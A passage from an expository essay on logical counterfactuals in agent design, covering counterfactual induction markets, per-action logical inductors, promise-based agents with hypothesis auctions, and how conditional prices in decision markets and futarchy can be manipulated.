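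So he uses the ratio only as an upper limit. A valuation assigns each sentence a number $V_A(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 that obeys these rules:

- $V_A(\varphi)\le \ell(A,\varphi)/\ell^*(A)$.
- If two sentences are equivalent given $A$ by the meaning of "and", "or" and "not" alone, they have the same value.
- $V_A(\varphi)+V_A(\neg\varphi)=1$.
- $V_A(A)=1$.
- $V_A(\varphi\vee\psi)\le V_A(\varphi)+V_A(\psi)$.

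Here $\ell^*(A)$ is the length of the shortest contradiction from $A$ plus any one sentence that follows from $A$ by "and", "or" and "not" alone. Appel counts lengths so that a contradiction from $\varphi$ and a contradiction from $\psi$ combine into a contradiction from "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" whose length is the sum of the two. The limits for $\varphi$ and "not $\varphi$" then add up to at least 1, so they are compatible with the third rule.

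For example, suppose the premise consists of axioms of arithmetic and "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 3", when the digit is really a 7. Reaching a contradiction requires computing the digit, so we'll take $\ell^*(A)$ to be a million characters. This length and the others in the table are made up.

| Sentence added to the premise | Shortest contradiction, in characters | Permitted value |
|---|---|---|
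| "That digit is even" | 200 | at most 0.0002 |
| "That digit is odd" | 1,000,000 | at least 0.9998 |
| "1+1=3" | 100 | at most 0.0001 |
| A false claim about the 40,000th digit | 400,000 | at most 0.4 |
| A false claim about the 87,654th digit | 1,000,000 | anything from 0 to 1 |

In this imaginary world, the digit is 3 and therefore odd, and 1+1 is still 2. A fact that takes nearly half as much work to establish as the falsity of the premise is only partly guaranteed to hold there, and a fact that takes just as much work is not guaranteed at all. These limits stay the same after someone refutes the premise, whereas in an ordinary logical inductor the refutation sends the premise's probability to 0, which leaves probabilities conditional on it undefined.

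### The market for impossible worlds

In Appel's market, traders bet against sentences. A bet against $\varphi$ in the world of $A$ gains $\mathbb{P}_A(\varphi)-V_A(\varphi)$, and a trader who wants to bet on $\varphi$ bets against "not $\varphi$". Many valuations satisfy the rules, so the market assesses a trader's holdings under every valuation that the proof search hasn't yet excluded. These valuations take the place of plausible worlds. The search excludes more of them whenever it finds a shorter contradiction or shows that there is none below a certain length.

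The aim is still that no efficient trader can exploit the market. The main theorem, in *Counterfactual induction algorithm sketch fixpoint proof*, covers a single day. Let $T(\mathbb{P})_{A,\varphi}$ be the number of bets that the traders jointly make against $\varphi$ under $A$ when prices are $\mathbb{P}$. If $T$ is continuous, there are prices such that, for every valuation $V$,

$$\sum_{A,\varphi}T(\mathbb{P})_{A,\varphi}\,\bigl(\mathbb{P}_A(\varphi)-V_A(\varphi)\bigr)\le 0.$$

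So the traders can't jointly gain anything, whichever valuation is right.

The proof starts from trial prices and takes the bundle of sentences that traders bet against at those prices. It maps the trial prices to the set of permitted price systems that make this bundle as cheap as possible. By Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed point theorem to maps whose outputs are sets, some price system belongs to the set it is mapped to. At those prices the bundle costs no more than it is worth in any valuation, so betting against it can't make money. A program can find approximately right prices by brute force, and the traders' budgets work much as they do in the original algorithm.

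The market's prices obey one more rule, that a sentence never costs more than a sentence it implies. Appel thought that valuations could break this rule, and *Counterfactual induction lemma 4* spends a long construction on bridging the gap. But there is no gap. If $\varphi$ implies $\psi$ given $A$, then "$\psi$ or not $\varphi$" has the value 1, and the rules for "or" and "not" give

$$1\le V_A(\psi)+V_A(\neg\varphi)=V_A(\psi)+1-V_A(\varphi),$$

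so $V_A(\varphi)\le V_A(\psi)$. The lemma is true, and one line proves it.

A more serious gap is that Appel hadn't shown that a valuation always exists. He could satisfy the first four rules together but had trouble adding the fifth, and the algorithm assumes that all five can be satisfied at once. He also postponed the question of which of a logical inductor's good properties this market would share.

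The values are not probabilities either. In Appel's example, exactly one of four events happens, and a valuation can give 1/2 to each event, each pair and each group of three. A trader could bet against all four groups of three. If the market's prices were probabilities, the groups would cost 3 in total, because each event belongs to three of them. They are worth only 2 under this valuation, so the trader would make a sure profit of 1. The market therefore has to use prices that don't add up like probabilities.

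This would be awkward for an agent that needs expected utilities, because two ways of calculating them that always agree for ordinary probabilities could give different answers. Suppose the four events yield utilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Multiplying each utility by the price of its event and adding the results gives 1, as if the best outcome were certain. Averaging the prices of "$U>0$", "$U>1/3$" and "$U>2/3$", as Garrabrant and colleagues do, gives 1/2.

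A commenter objected that $\ell^*(A)$ must always be tiny, because one could add an outright contradiction to $A$ and finish in one step. Appel answered that only sentences that follow from $A$ by "and", "or" and "not" count. The premise about pi implies a contradiction only through arithmetic. The design can't handle a premise like "$\varphi$ and not $\varphi$", which contradicts itself without any arithmetic.

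I think the deepest problem is older than the market.

*Counterfactual Induction* builds on an earlier conjecture that $\varphi$ is a counterfactual consequence of $\psi$ when there is a short proof that $\psi$ implies $\varphi$. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world that pays an agent 5 unless it takes option 1, which pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. If the agent's program takes option 1 only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, there is a short proof that taking option 1 implies a payoff of 0. But picking an option doesn't make arithmetic inconsistent, so the counterfactual payoff should surely be 10.

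Appel's rules give the wrong answer here. "The payoff is 10" contradicts the premise within a few lines. If the premise's axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, the premise alone never leads to a contradiction, because a consistent Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The rules therefore assign a payoff of 10 the value 0. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes another valuation based on proof lengths to save the conjecture, but an update to the post reports a counterexample to that version too.

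### A separate market for each action

"Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor. In Benson-Tilsen's design, which he credits partly to Garrabrant, each trader is a program that takes the day number and a possible action as inputs. On day $n$, the agent follows four steps.

1. It recomputes the prices and its own choices for every earlier day.
2. For each available action $a$, it gives $a$ to all the traders. They place their orders, and the usual algorithm turns these into a set of prices $\mathbb{P}_n[a]$.
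3. It calculates the expected utility of each action from that action's own prices,
$$\mathbb{E}_n[a](U_n)=\sum_{\sigma}\mathbb{P}_n[a](\sigma)\,U_n(\sigma),$$
where $\sigma$ runs over strings of $n$ bits that each describe a possible world.
4. It takes the action $a_n$ with the highest expected utility and enters only the prices $\mathbb{P}_n[a_n]$ in its records.

This calculation never divides by the probability of an action. The probabilities in each market add up to 1 over all possible worlds, whether or not the agent is likely to take the action. "Left" is an input to the traders' programs, so it has no price that could fall to zero.

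The traders' budgets depend only on the bets they made when their input was the action the agent took. The recorded prices $\mathbb{P}_1[a_1],\mathbb{P}_2[a_2],\dots$ form a logical inductor, even against traders who can see the agent's actions. If the agent goes left every other day, no efficient trader can exploit the market for left on those days.

The same isn't true of the prices for an action that the agent doesn't take. Suppose the agent has always gone right and found a prize half the time, while the left road always has a prize. One trader understands the roads and prices the prize at 1 when its input is "left" and 0.5 when it is "right". Another ignores its input and always uses 0.5. A third uses 0 for left and 0.5 for right. On every recorded day the input was "right", so all three made the same bets and the same profits. The trader that started with the most money therefore has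 the most influence on the value of left, and the record contains no evidence that would justify shifting money from one to another.

Benson-Tilsen expects that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals", meaning false beliefs about an action that survive because they keep the agent from taking it. Garrabrant considers this the same phenomenon as the rich trader keeping an agent from taking 10 dollars. Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme only as a natural baseline. The scheme removes the division, and with it the tiny prices that a poor trader could move, but the agent still has to go left occasionally to find out who was right.

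### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues start from a game with two options. The first, safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same game, and 0 otherwise. An agent can't consistently know both rewards and choose the larger one, because the second option gives the larger reward exactly when the agent doesn't choose it.

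Their theory therefore leaves the reward for an untaken option undefined. On each day $t$, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and makes an estimate $e_t$ of the reward $r_t$ it will get, which lies between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$ each day. The criterion has two conditions.

The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

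$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

It must also have a good reason for rejecting a hypothesis. It rejects a hypothesis on any day when the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If this happens on infinitely many days, there must be a set $M$ of test days on which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended and the rewards fell further and further short of the promises:

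$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t)\to-\infty,$$

where $T$ runs through the days of rejection.

Either condition is easy to meet without the other. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid rejecting any hypothesis by always estimating 1, since no hypothesis can promise more than 1. To meet both, it must get the rewards that reliable hypotheses promise. In the game above, the hypothesis "take the safe option and get 0.5" always delivers the reward it promises, so the agent can reject it on only finitely many days. After that, the agent's estimates are at least 0.5, and to avoid overestimating it must take the safe option on nearly all days. It can do this without working out what reward the other option would have given.

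The same reasoning handles uncertainty about mathematics without assigning any probabilities. Suppose that each day the agent chooses between a known sum $x_t$ and the value of a remote binary digit of pi. One hypothesis recommends the known sum and promises exactly that amount. Others recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 0.5. If nobody can predict the digits within the available computing time, these promises hold up under testing. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of 0.5 and $x_t$, so it learns to take the digit only when the known sum is below 0.5.

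Promises let the agent compare each reward with what the hypothesis predicted for that day's options. An agent that compared only the average rewards of different policies could reach the wrong conclusion because it tested them on different days. For instance, "always take the largest number" might look worse than a foolish policy if the agent tried it mostly on days when all the numbers were small.

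### An auction among hypotheses

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction each day. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money and soon has too little to win.

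Each hypothesis also gets a small daily allowance, which in one version is $1/(n\,i^2)$ for the $i$-th hypothesis on day $n$. Each hypothesis's allowance grows without limit over time, so any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate can eventually afford another test. But the total paid out per day across all hypotheses shrinks to zero. The agent's total estimates can exceed its total rewards by no more than the total allowance paid so far, so its average overestimate also shrinks to zero.

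The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1, but would never test it, because the agent would never choose the recommended option.

An agent can keep underestimating an option if its tests of that option are unrepresentative. The criterion requires a set of tests in which the option yields less than promised, but these tests need not resemble ordinary days. Oesterheld and colleagues use this to prove that two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The players coordinate so that whenever one tests defection, the other also defects. Each test therefore yields the 1 point for mutual defection, not the 3 points that a hypothesis might promise for defecting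 against a cooperator. This outcome is good, but an opponent who could foresee the tests might use the same method to discredit a good option.

The theory also judges each choice only by that day's reward. It doesn't protect an agent from a fatal option, since a hypothesis that promises a high enough reward for that option will eventually be tested. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* credits Oesterheld with solving the problem of untaken actions, but finds new problems when an auction has to support plans that last several days. A bidder with such a plan needs a guarantee that no one will outbid it halfway through. But if bidders can buy a whole plan and refuse to sell, one that starts out rich may use its steady income to keep the others out.

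A bidder that must sell to anyone who offers more than it paid can lose money to the "hyena", a trader that sees the outcome before deciding whether to buy. Suppose an action leads to a coin flip and then pays 15 on heads and 5 on tails, so it is worth 10 on average. A sensible bidder pays 10 for the right to the reward. If the coin lands heads, the hyena buys the right for slightly more than 10. If it lands tails, the hyena does not buy, and the bidder gets 5. The bidder therefore gets about 7.50 on average for its 10. Since the hyena only has to beat the original price, the bidder breaks even only by paying 5, the reward on tails. It may then lose the auction to a bidder with an inferior action.

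Rival hyenas would push the resale price up towards 15, but the rules don't guarantee any rivals. The post considers letting bids depend on the coin, or adding a separate prediction market. It warns that tying that market too closely to the auction could make agents explore too little again, because nobody observes what untaken actions would have done.

### The fork under each design

The agent from the earlier example wins every time it goes left and, for simplicity, gets exactly 0.5 whenever it goes right. It has been going right, and a manipulator wants it to keep doing so. In the first four rows of the table, the manipulator achieves this by holding the value of going left at 0.1.

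| Design | What the manipulator does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of prices, with "left" at 0.0001 at first | Buys "left and no prize" | 0.00081 per share |
| Appel's market, with a short proof that left wins | Bets against the prize under the premise "left" | About 0.90 per bet |
| Appel's market, without such a proof | Makes the same bet | 0.90 per bet tied up indefinitely |
| Separate market for each action | Sells "prize" when its input is "left" | Nothing while the agent goes right |
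| Auction among hypotheses | Promises 1 for going right | 0.50 a day |

In Appel's market, the premise is some axioms plus "the agent goes left on day $n$". Deriving a contradiction from this premise alone requires running the agent and its whole market, which might take 3 million characters. If a simple rule puts the prize on the left, adding "the agent finds no prize" leads to a contradiction in perhaps 300 characters. The value of the prize is then at least 0.9999, and anyone who bets against it at a price of 0.1 loses about 0.90. Becoming surer that the agent will go right doesn't reduce this loss.

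But if the agent can learn that left wins only from experience, there may be no short proof. Both "prize" and "no prize" then have a limit near 1, and the price can take almost any value. A manipulator that holds the price at 0.1 needs nine times as much money as its opponents, as it would with a bound contract. No later proof settles the bet, so neither side gets its stake back, and each can influence infinitely many days only by making smaller and smaller bets. When the agent does go left, the premise is true and the bet is settled as usual.

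With a separate market for each action, the manipulator also needs nine times as much money as the traders who disagree with it. But the market discards the bets on left as soon as the agent goes right, so a manipulator with enough money can repeat them every day. These bets don't tie up money while the manipulator waits for a refund, as a conditional contract would. The manipulator can also get rich by accurately predicting what happens when the agent goes right, and then use its influence to misprice going left.

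In the auction, nobody can bet that left is worthless, so a manipulator can make the agent go right only by winning the auction for right. Once a hypothesis that promises 1 for going left has enough money to bid 1, the manipulator must also bid 1 and win the tie. It then receives 0.5, so it loses 0.5 each day it does this. With the allowances above, all hypotheses together receive about 24 in the first million days, which would cover that loss for fewer than 50 days.

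However, the agent goes right, without anyone having to pay for it, until the hypothesis that favours left has enough money to outbid an honest bid of 0.5 for right. This takes 4 days if the hypothesis is second on the list, 51 days if it is third, about 150,000 days if it is fifth, and about $3\times10^{21}$ days if it is tenth. One test of going left is then enough, because the reward of 1 lets the hypothesis bid 1 from the next day on.

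A larger allowance speeds this up. If the $i$-th hypothesis gets $1/(\sqrt{n}\,i^2)$ on day $n$, the tenth can afford its first test after about 660 days. But by then the hypotheses have received about 82 in total, so the agent's estimates could have exceeded its rewards by up to 0.12 a day on average.

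## The same problem in markets that guide decisions

Human traders have the same problem when somebody uses conditional prices to make decisions. In a decision market, an idea the economist Robin Hanson published in 1999, traders bet on what will happen under each option, and a decision maker takes the option with the best price. In futarchy, Hanson's name for government by such markets, voters would decide what counts as a good outcome, and traders would bet on which policies bring it about.

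*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a project manager who must hire one of two developers, A or B. She opens one market on whether A will finish the project on time if she hires A, and another on the same question for B. If she hires A, bets on B are void and the stakes are returned. So if the price for B is wrongly low, the manager hires A, nobody finds out how B would have done, and those who drove the price down lose nothing. The agent at the fork has the same problem, except that the bettors there are programs instead of people.

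Without a decision market, she would have to infer conditional prices from other market prices. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) does this for the candidate Graham Platner, and estimates that he was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning by about 10 percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. If the price of his dropping out rises by 20 points and the price of a Democratic win rises by 2, his dropping out should raise the Democrats' chance of winning by 10 points compared with his staying in. But this only works if the news that moved the prices changed nothing except his chance of dropping out. A decision market avoids this guesswork because people trade the conditional bets directly.

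Some designs don't use refunds. The slides for Hanson's talk *Conditional Markets* describe splitting a dollar into four shares, one for each combination of war or no war with a troop move or no troop move. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* recommends the same for any two decisions, and calculates the probability of a good outcome given decision A as P(Good and A)/P(A). A logical inductor uses the same ratio, so this probability is just as cheap to manipulate when A is very unlikely. In a market with refunds, a manipulator has to put up more money but gets it back if A doesn't happen.

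### Making the worse developer win

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that a trader in a decision market can gain by lying even if the trader doesn't care who gets the job. Suppose the markets give A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and B an 80 percent chance. A trader knows that A's chance is really 70 percent and that B's is correct.

The manager pays traders with a scoring rule, a formula that rewards accurate forecasts. A forecast $p$ scores $-100\,(x-p)^2$ dollars, where $x$ is 1 if the project finishes on time and 0 if it doesn't. Each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. A trader who believes the chance is $q$ and moves the forecast from $p$ to $q$ expects to earn $100\,(q-p)^2$ dollars.

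If the trader is honest, the forecasts become 70 and 80, and the manager hires B. The trader earns nothing, because the only improved forecast was for A, and that market is now void. If the trader instead corrects A to 70 and pushes B down to 69, the manager hires A. The trader then expects to earn 1 dollar for the correction, and the lie about B costs nothing because that market is void. The manager gets a 70 percent chance that the project finishes on time instead of an 80 percent chance.

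The lie costs nothing only if the manager hires A. A later trader who moved B back from 69 to 80 would get B hired and expect to earn 1.21 dollars at the liar's expense. But the correction has to be large enough to change the decision. If the liar had pushed B down to 10 and an honest trader could only afford to raise it to 40, the manager would still hire A and the honest trader would earn nothing. The rich trader in Garrabrant's example keeps an agent from taking 10 dollars in the same way.

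According to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, traders have an incentive to manipulate prices because some of the markets end up void and the prices influence which ones. Traders who care about the decision itself have a further reason to lie, which Chen, Gao and colleagues study in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*.

Othman and Sandholm found that a manager can get a single expert to reveal the best option by paying the expert in a suitable way. But they proved that if several experts report in turn and the manager always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for every expert.

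### Paying more for unlikely choices

Chen, Kash and colleagues restore honesty by having the manager choose at random, giving every option some chance, and divide each payment by the probability she gave the option she took.

Let $d_a$ be the probability that she takes option $a$, and let $Q_{a,o}$ be the trader's probability of outcome $o$ if she does. Write $s_o(P_a)$ for the ordinary score of the forecast $P_a$ when the outcome is $o$. The trader's expected score is then

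$$\sum_a d_a\sum_o Q_{a,o}\,\frac{s_o(P_a)}{d_a}=\sum_a\sum_o Q_{a,o}\,s_o(P_a).$$

The probabilities $d_a$ cancel, leaving a sum of expected scores from ordinary prediction markets, one per option. In each market, the honest forecast has the highest expected score. The trader can still influence whom the manager hires, but no longer gains by doing so.

Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 90 percent of the time and the other one 10 percent of the time. The table gives the trader's expected payment in dollars.

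| How the manager chooses and pays | Trader is honest | Trader pushes B down to 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the better forecast, ordinary payments | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hires the better forecast 90% of the time, ordinary payments | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Same, with payments divided by the probability | 1.00 | −0.21 |

So the developer market needs the larger payments as well as random choice. A logical inductor can rely on exploration alone because a trader who lies about an action on every suitable day loses repeatedly. The developer market runs only once, so its single payment has to be large enough to make up for all the times when the bet would have been void.

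Chen and colleagues also prove that honesty can be strictly best for every trader only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the manager would never hire B after certain final forecasts, two traders who disagree only about B would agree on the expected payment from any given report. Honesty then could not be strictly best for both, because each would have to expect a higher payment from their own honest report than from the other's.

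A manager who wants to take the best option almost every time needs a lot of money in reserve. With the scoring rule above and a starting forecast of 50 percent, the ordinary payments to all traders together can't exceed 25 dollars, however many of them there are, because each trader is paid only for the change since the last forecast. Dividing by the probability gives these maximum payments:

| Probability of the option | Payment for each dollar of ordinary score | Manager's largest total payment |
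|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10 | $250 |
| 0.01 | $100 | $2,500 |
| 0.0001 | $10,000 | $250,000 |

The largest payment grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A manager with 2,500 dollars must therefore give even the worse developer a 1 percent chance of being hired. This is tolerable for hiring, but the theorem also applies to catastrophic options.

### Who carries the risk

Most people who bet in markets are used to buying shares, not to submitting forecasts for a score. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, turn the scheme into one with shares. If the manager takes option $j$ with probability $\phi_j$, a share in "option $j$, and the project finishes on time" pays $1/\phi_j$ dollars if both things happen and nothing otherwise. There are no refunds. A trader who thinks option $j$ gives a probability $p$ of finishing on time values the share at

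$$\phi_j\times p\times\frac{1}{\phi_j}=p,$$

so its price is a conditional probability that nobody has to calculate as a ratio.

If the option has probability 0.0001 and would succeed nine times in ten, a share pays 10,000 dollars about once in 11,000 times, so it is worth 90 cents. The buyer can lose at most that 90 cents, whereas under the scoring rule a trader who makes a forecast worse may owe a scaled-up penalty. But the manager bears more risk. She may owe a million dollars to someone who buys 100 shares, and she can't know her worst loss in advance because traders can buy as many shares as they like.

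Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that insurers could take over part of this risk. A pair of shares, one for finishing on time and one for finishing late, costs 1 dollar and pays $1/\phi_j$ dollars if the manager takes the option, whatever the outcome. An insurer who sells 100 pairs on the option above collects 100 dollars and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of owing a million. With enough insurers, the manager can take her favourite option almost every time and still know the most she could lose.

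This design also makes manipulation expensive on average. To hold the price of success at 10 cents when it should be 90, a manipulator has to pay 90 cents each for shares in "late" that are worth 10. The manipulator loses an expected 80 cents per share, whether the option has a probability of 0.5 or 0.0001. In the logical inductor, the same distortion cost less than a tenth of a cent per share.

However, the argument for honesty assumes that traders care only about their average winnings. Real traders can run out of money while they wait for a rare win. The Kelly criterion is a betting rule that makes a trader's wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. An honest trader following it would stake 42 percent of their wealth on success at 10 cents if the option had a probability of 0.5, but only 0.008 percent if it had a probability of 0.0001. At the lower probability, a trader with 1,250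 dollars would buy a single share. So careful traders still bet very little against the manipulator when the option is very unlikely, although the manipulator now takes a real risk too.

### What an honest price means

Even if nobody manipulates the market, a conditional price may be a bad guide to action. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) argues that these markets estimate the probability of A given that B happens, while a decision maker needs the probability of A if she makes B happen. For example, people with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, but mostly because they are richer, thinner and healthier. A market on whether a random person will die should use this correlation, even though it is weak evidence about the effect of taking vitamin D.

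Decisions can be informative in the same way. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better for Tesla than Elon Musk, but have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may also harm the company to destroy his wealth. The share price conditional on firing him could then be lower than the price conditional on keeping him, even though firing him would help.

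Letting market prices decide which action to take doesn't remove the problem, as Dynomight shows with two coins. Coin A has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Coin B is rigged to land the same way on every flip, with a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. The market's operator will flip the coin with the higher price, pay 1 dollar per share if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. A trader should pay more for B than for A, because if other people discover that B always lands tails, they will sell, B's price will fall below A's, and the trader will get a refund.

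Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, tested this with a market where the nature of coin B would be revealed a day before closing. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders bid coin B up to about 90 percent. They could reasonably have bid almost 100, because a buyer who knows the coin's nature will be revealed in time either wins a dollar or gets their money back. The market would still lead to the right choice in this case, since everyone learns the truth before the flip.

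Dynomight's second version removes that protection. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that someone reveals the nature of coin B. So it is equally likely that the closing or the revelation comes first. Let $h$ be the chance that B always lands heads. If B is the favourite, its fair price $u$ satisfies

$$u=\tfrac12\,h+\tfrac12\bigl(h+(1-h)\,u\bigr),\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{2h}{1+h}.$$

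For $h=0.59$, the price is about 74 cents. B's price stays above A's 60 cents as long as $h$ is above 0.43. Half the time, the market could therefore flip a coin with a 43 percent chance of heads instead of one with a 60 percent chance.

Dynomight also offers a theorem that no change to the payouts can fix this, as long as bets are refunded whenever the final price is below some threshold. Two beliefs can agree about everything that happens when the price ends above the threshold but disagree about what the option would have yielded otherwise. A bet has the same expected payout under both, so a trader would bid the same under either. Chen and colleagues use much the same argument to show that every option needs some chance of being chosen. The theorem no longer applies if the decision maker follows the same remedy and sometimes takes the option despite a low price.

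### Hanson's defence

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He says the prices go wrong only when the decision is based on information that comes out after traders set them. He recommends letting people who know what the decision maker knows trade, and making the decision at an announced time, right after the prices form. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can offer "wait" as a third option each day. A bet on flipping coin B today is then worth 59 cents, since no one can learn anything between the bet and the flip.

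*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, adds that the order often does little harm. In its example, a board knows exactly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only a range. The conditional price is higher for keeping the executive, even though the traders' own information favours firing him. But Hanson chose the numbers to produce the worst case, and for most other relationships between the two values, the better option still has the higher price.

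A commenter on Dynomight's post defends the ranking in another way, arguing that the best option can still come first when the price of an unlikely option is badly wrong. Suppose that amputating a leg is the best cancer treatment for 1 patient in 100, and that scans will soon show whether this patient is the one. Bets on recovery given amputation count only if the scans recommend it, so traders bid their price far above the patient's actual chance of benefiting. But a trader who pushed that price above every other treatment's before the scans would cause the amputation and probably lose the bet.

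This argument works when the trader whose trade changes which option leads can't count on anyone learning more before the decision. In Dynomight's second coin game, that trader can count on it, so buying B is profitable even for the trader who puts it in the lead. Hanson's timing rule covers that case, and together the two arguments are a decent defence of markets where traders have enough money to correct mistakes.

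They don't prevent the trap at the fork. The agent there does what Hanson recommends, acting as soon as it consults its prices and using nothing else, but a rich trader can still trap it. The commenter suspects that decision markets have the same problem. Someone rich enough might get a bad option chosen and never lose the money, because the bets on the better option never settle.

Random decisions would settle these conditional bets, but Hanson thinks rejecting a good proposal is much less harmful than adopting a bad one. He therefore suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the proposals that a market would otherwise accept. This gives traders a reason to estimate properly what would happen without a proposal. But it provides no evidence of what would happen if a proposal the market would reject were adopted. The agent lacks the same kind of evidence about going left.

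### Refunding almost everyone

*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* describes a way to get both kinds of evidence while rarely acting at random. In 99.9 percent of cases, all bettors get a refund and the decision maker uses the prices as she likes. In the other 0.1 percent, she picks an option at random and the bets on that option count. A random pick gives no evidence about the coin, the board or the patient, so the prices should reflect what each option would cause.

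Since the bets count so rarely, she has to offer traders about 1,000 times as much to make their research worthwhile, so a $10,000 subsidy becomes $10 million. According to the post, this costs little more on average, because she pays it only once in 1,000 times and an insurer could cover it for slightly more than $10,000. Another suggestion is to run 1,000 markets at once, let people use the same money in all of them, and settle only one.

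In the comments, one reader objects that somebody who wants to skew a single market can now place large bets that almost never count, and that honest traders have less reason to oppose them. Someone replies that with a subsidy 1,000 times as large, everyone bets 1,000 times as much, so the expected punishment is the same. The reader answers that the punishment is also far more variable. The Kelly calculation supports the reader, because a trader with limited wealth wouldn't scale up their bets that much. Another commenter would pick terrible options at random less often than the others, which makes the scheme safer but makes bets on those options even less likely to count.

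### Experiments on moving prices

There is good evidence that people can manipulate ordinary prediction markets, at least a little. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, which then had around 10,000 active users. In each market, they chose at random whether to bet "yes" to raise the price by 5 percentage points, bet "no" to lower it by 5 points, or do nothing. They recorded about 600,000 hourly prices over 30 days, then checked prices once more after 60 days.

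The effect was still visible after 60 days. Other traders pushed prices part of the way back, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. Markets with more traders, more trading or a matching market on another site were harder to manipulate. A follow-up in markets whose currency users could exchange for US dollars gave broadly similar results. By contrast, the economist Colin Camerer found in 1998 that when he placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them after about 12 minutes, the bets stopped affecting the odds within about 20 minutes.

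Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their bets had lasting effects partly because a change of 5 points looked plausible. They didn't test whether someone could move a conditional price from 90 to 10 percent, or what happens when the condition is very unlikely. Traders who correct a price in their markets get paid when the event is settled. In a conditional market, traders who correct the price of an option that nobody takes only get a refund, so manipulation should, if anything, last longer there.

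The rule that sets Manifold's prices gives some idea of the cost. An automated dealer holds "yes" and "no" shares and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. If it held $L$ of each when the price was 50 percent, raising the price from $p$ to $p'$ costs

$$L\left(\sqrt{\frac{p'}{1-p'}}-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\right).$$

Suppose joint shares trade under this rule with $L=1000$. When B costs 0.0001, lowering the conditional price of A given B from 0.9 to 0.1 by buying "not A, and B" takes about 25 dollars. When B costs 0.5, the same change in the conditional price takes about 3,900 dollars. Manipulating the price in the unlikely case costs more than it did in the logical inductor, because the dealer always raises its price as it sells and trades even when that ties up its money, but 25 dollars is still very little to pay for influence over an important decision.

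Besides the coins, Manifold users have tried one other notable decision market, a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. He fixed his move before each round, traders bet on whether they would win the match given each of the three moves, and the market played the move with the highest price. The market won 4–3. Random play would win such a match half the time, so the result is almost no evidence about the quality of the prices. Also, none of the three moves was very unlikely to be chosen.

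*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* also points out that traders could earn 4 percent in a savings account instead. Suppose a conditional bet costs 50 cents, ties up the money for a year, and is worth 80 cents if the decision maker takes the option, a return of 60 percent. If she takes it half the time, the average return is 30 percent. If she takes it once in 1,000 times, the average return is 0.06 percent. Correcting the price beats the savings account only when the chance that she takes the option is nearly 7 percent or higher, so an unlikely option can stay badly mispriced without anyone manipulating it.

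## How people reason about hypotheticals and counterfactuals

A trader has little to gain from accurately pricing an option that nobody will choose. Outside markets, people often reason well about things that have never happened. Engineers, for example, design working machines for conditions they have never experienced. Appel thinks people can do this because they imagine the premise and work out what follows, as they do with the lumber shortage in Estonia, instead of dividing one probability by another. He thinks they reason this way even when the premise is fairly likely.

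Imagination is a good guide only if the world is regular enough. Suppose a machine has 20 switches and displays a number for each setting. If the numbers are unrelated, describing the machine takes a table with 1,048,576 rows, and the only way to learn a row is to try it. If instead the display starts at 0 and each switch adds a fixed amount when it is on, 20 tests, one per switch, are enough to predict all the other settings. Appel thinks physics resembles the second machine. A few laws describe how any starting condition will develop, and they have held up in many circumstances that don't normally occur in nature. He would call a counterfactual legitimate when a program much shorter than the full table describes how the outcome depends on the starting conditions.

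He also uses this to separate understanding from prediction, a distinction he takes from the physicist David Deutsch. Someone who understands a thing can do more than predict what will happen next, because they can also find an action that makes it do something unprecedented.

Ratios of prices work particularly badly for plans with several steps. A person can imagine a ten-step plan in ten steps, but an agent that takes each step with probability 1/10 carries out the whole plan with probability one in ten billion. The conditional value of the plan then depends on two prices near zero, even though no single step is rare.

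Appel offers both claims as observations about people in general. Psychologists have tested parts of them, mostly with premises much more likely than "the agent goes left".

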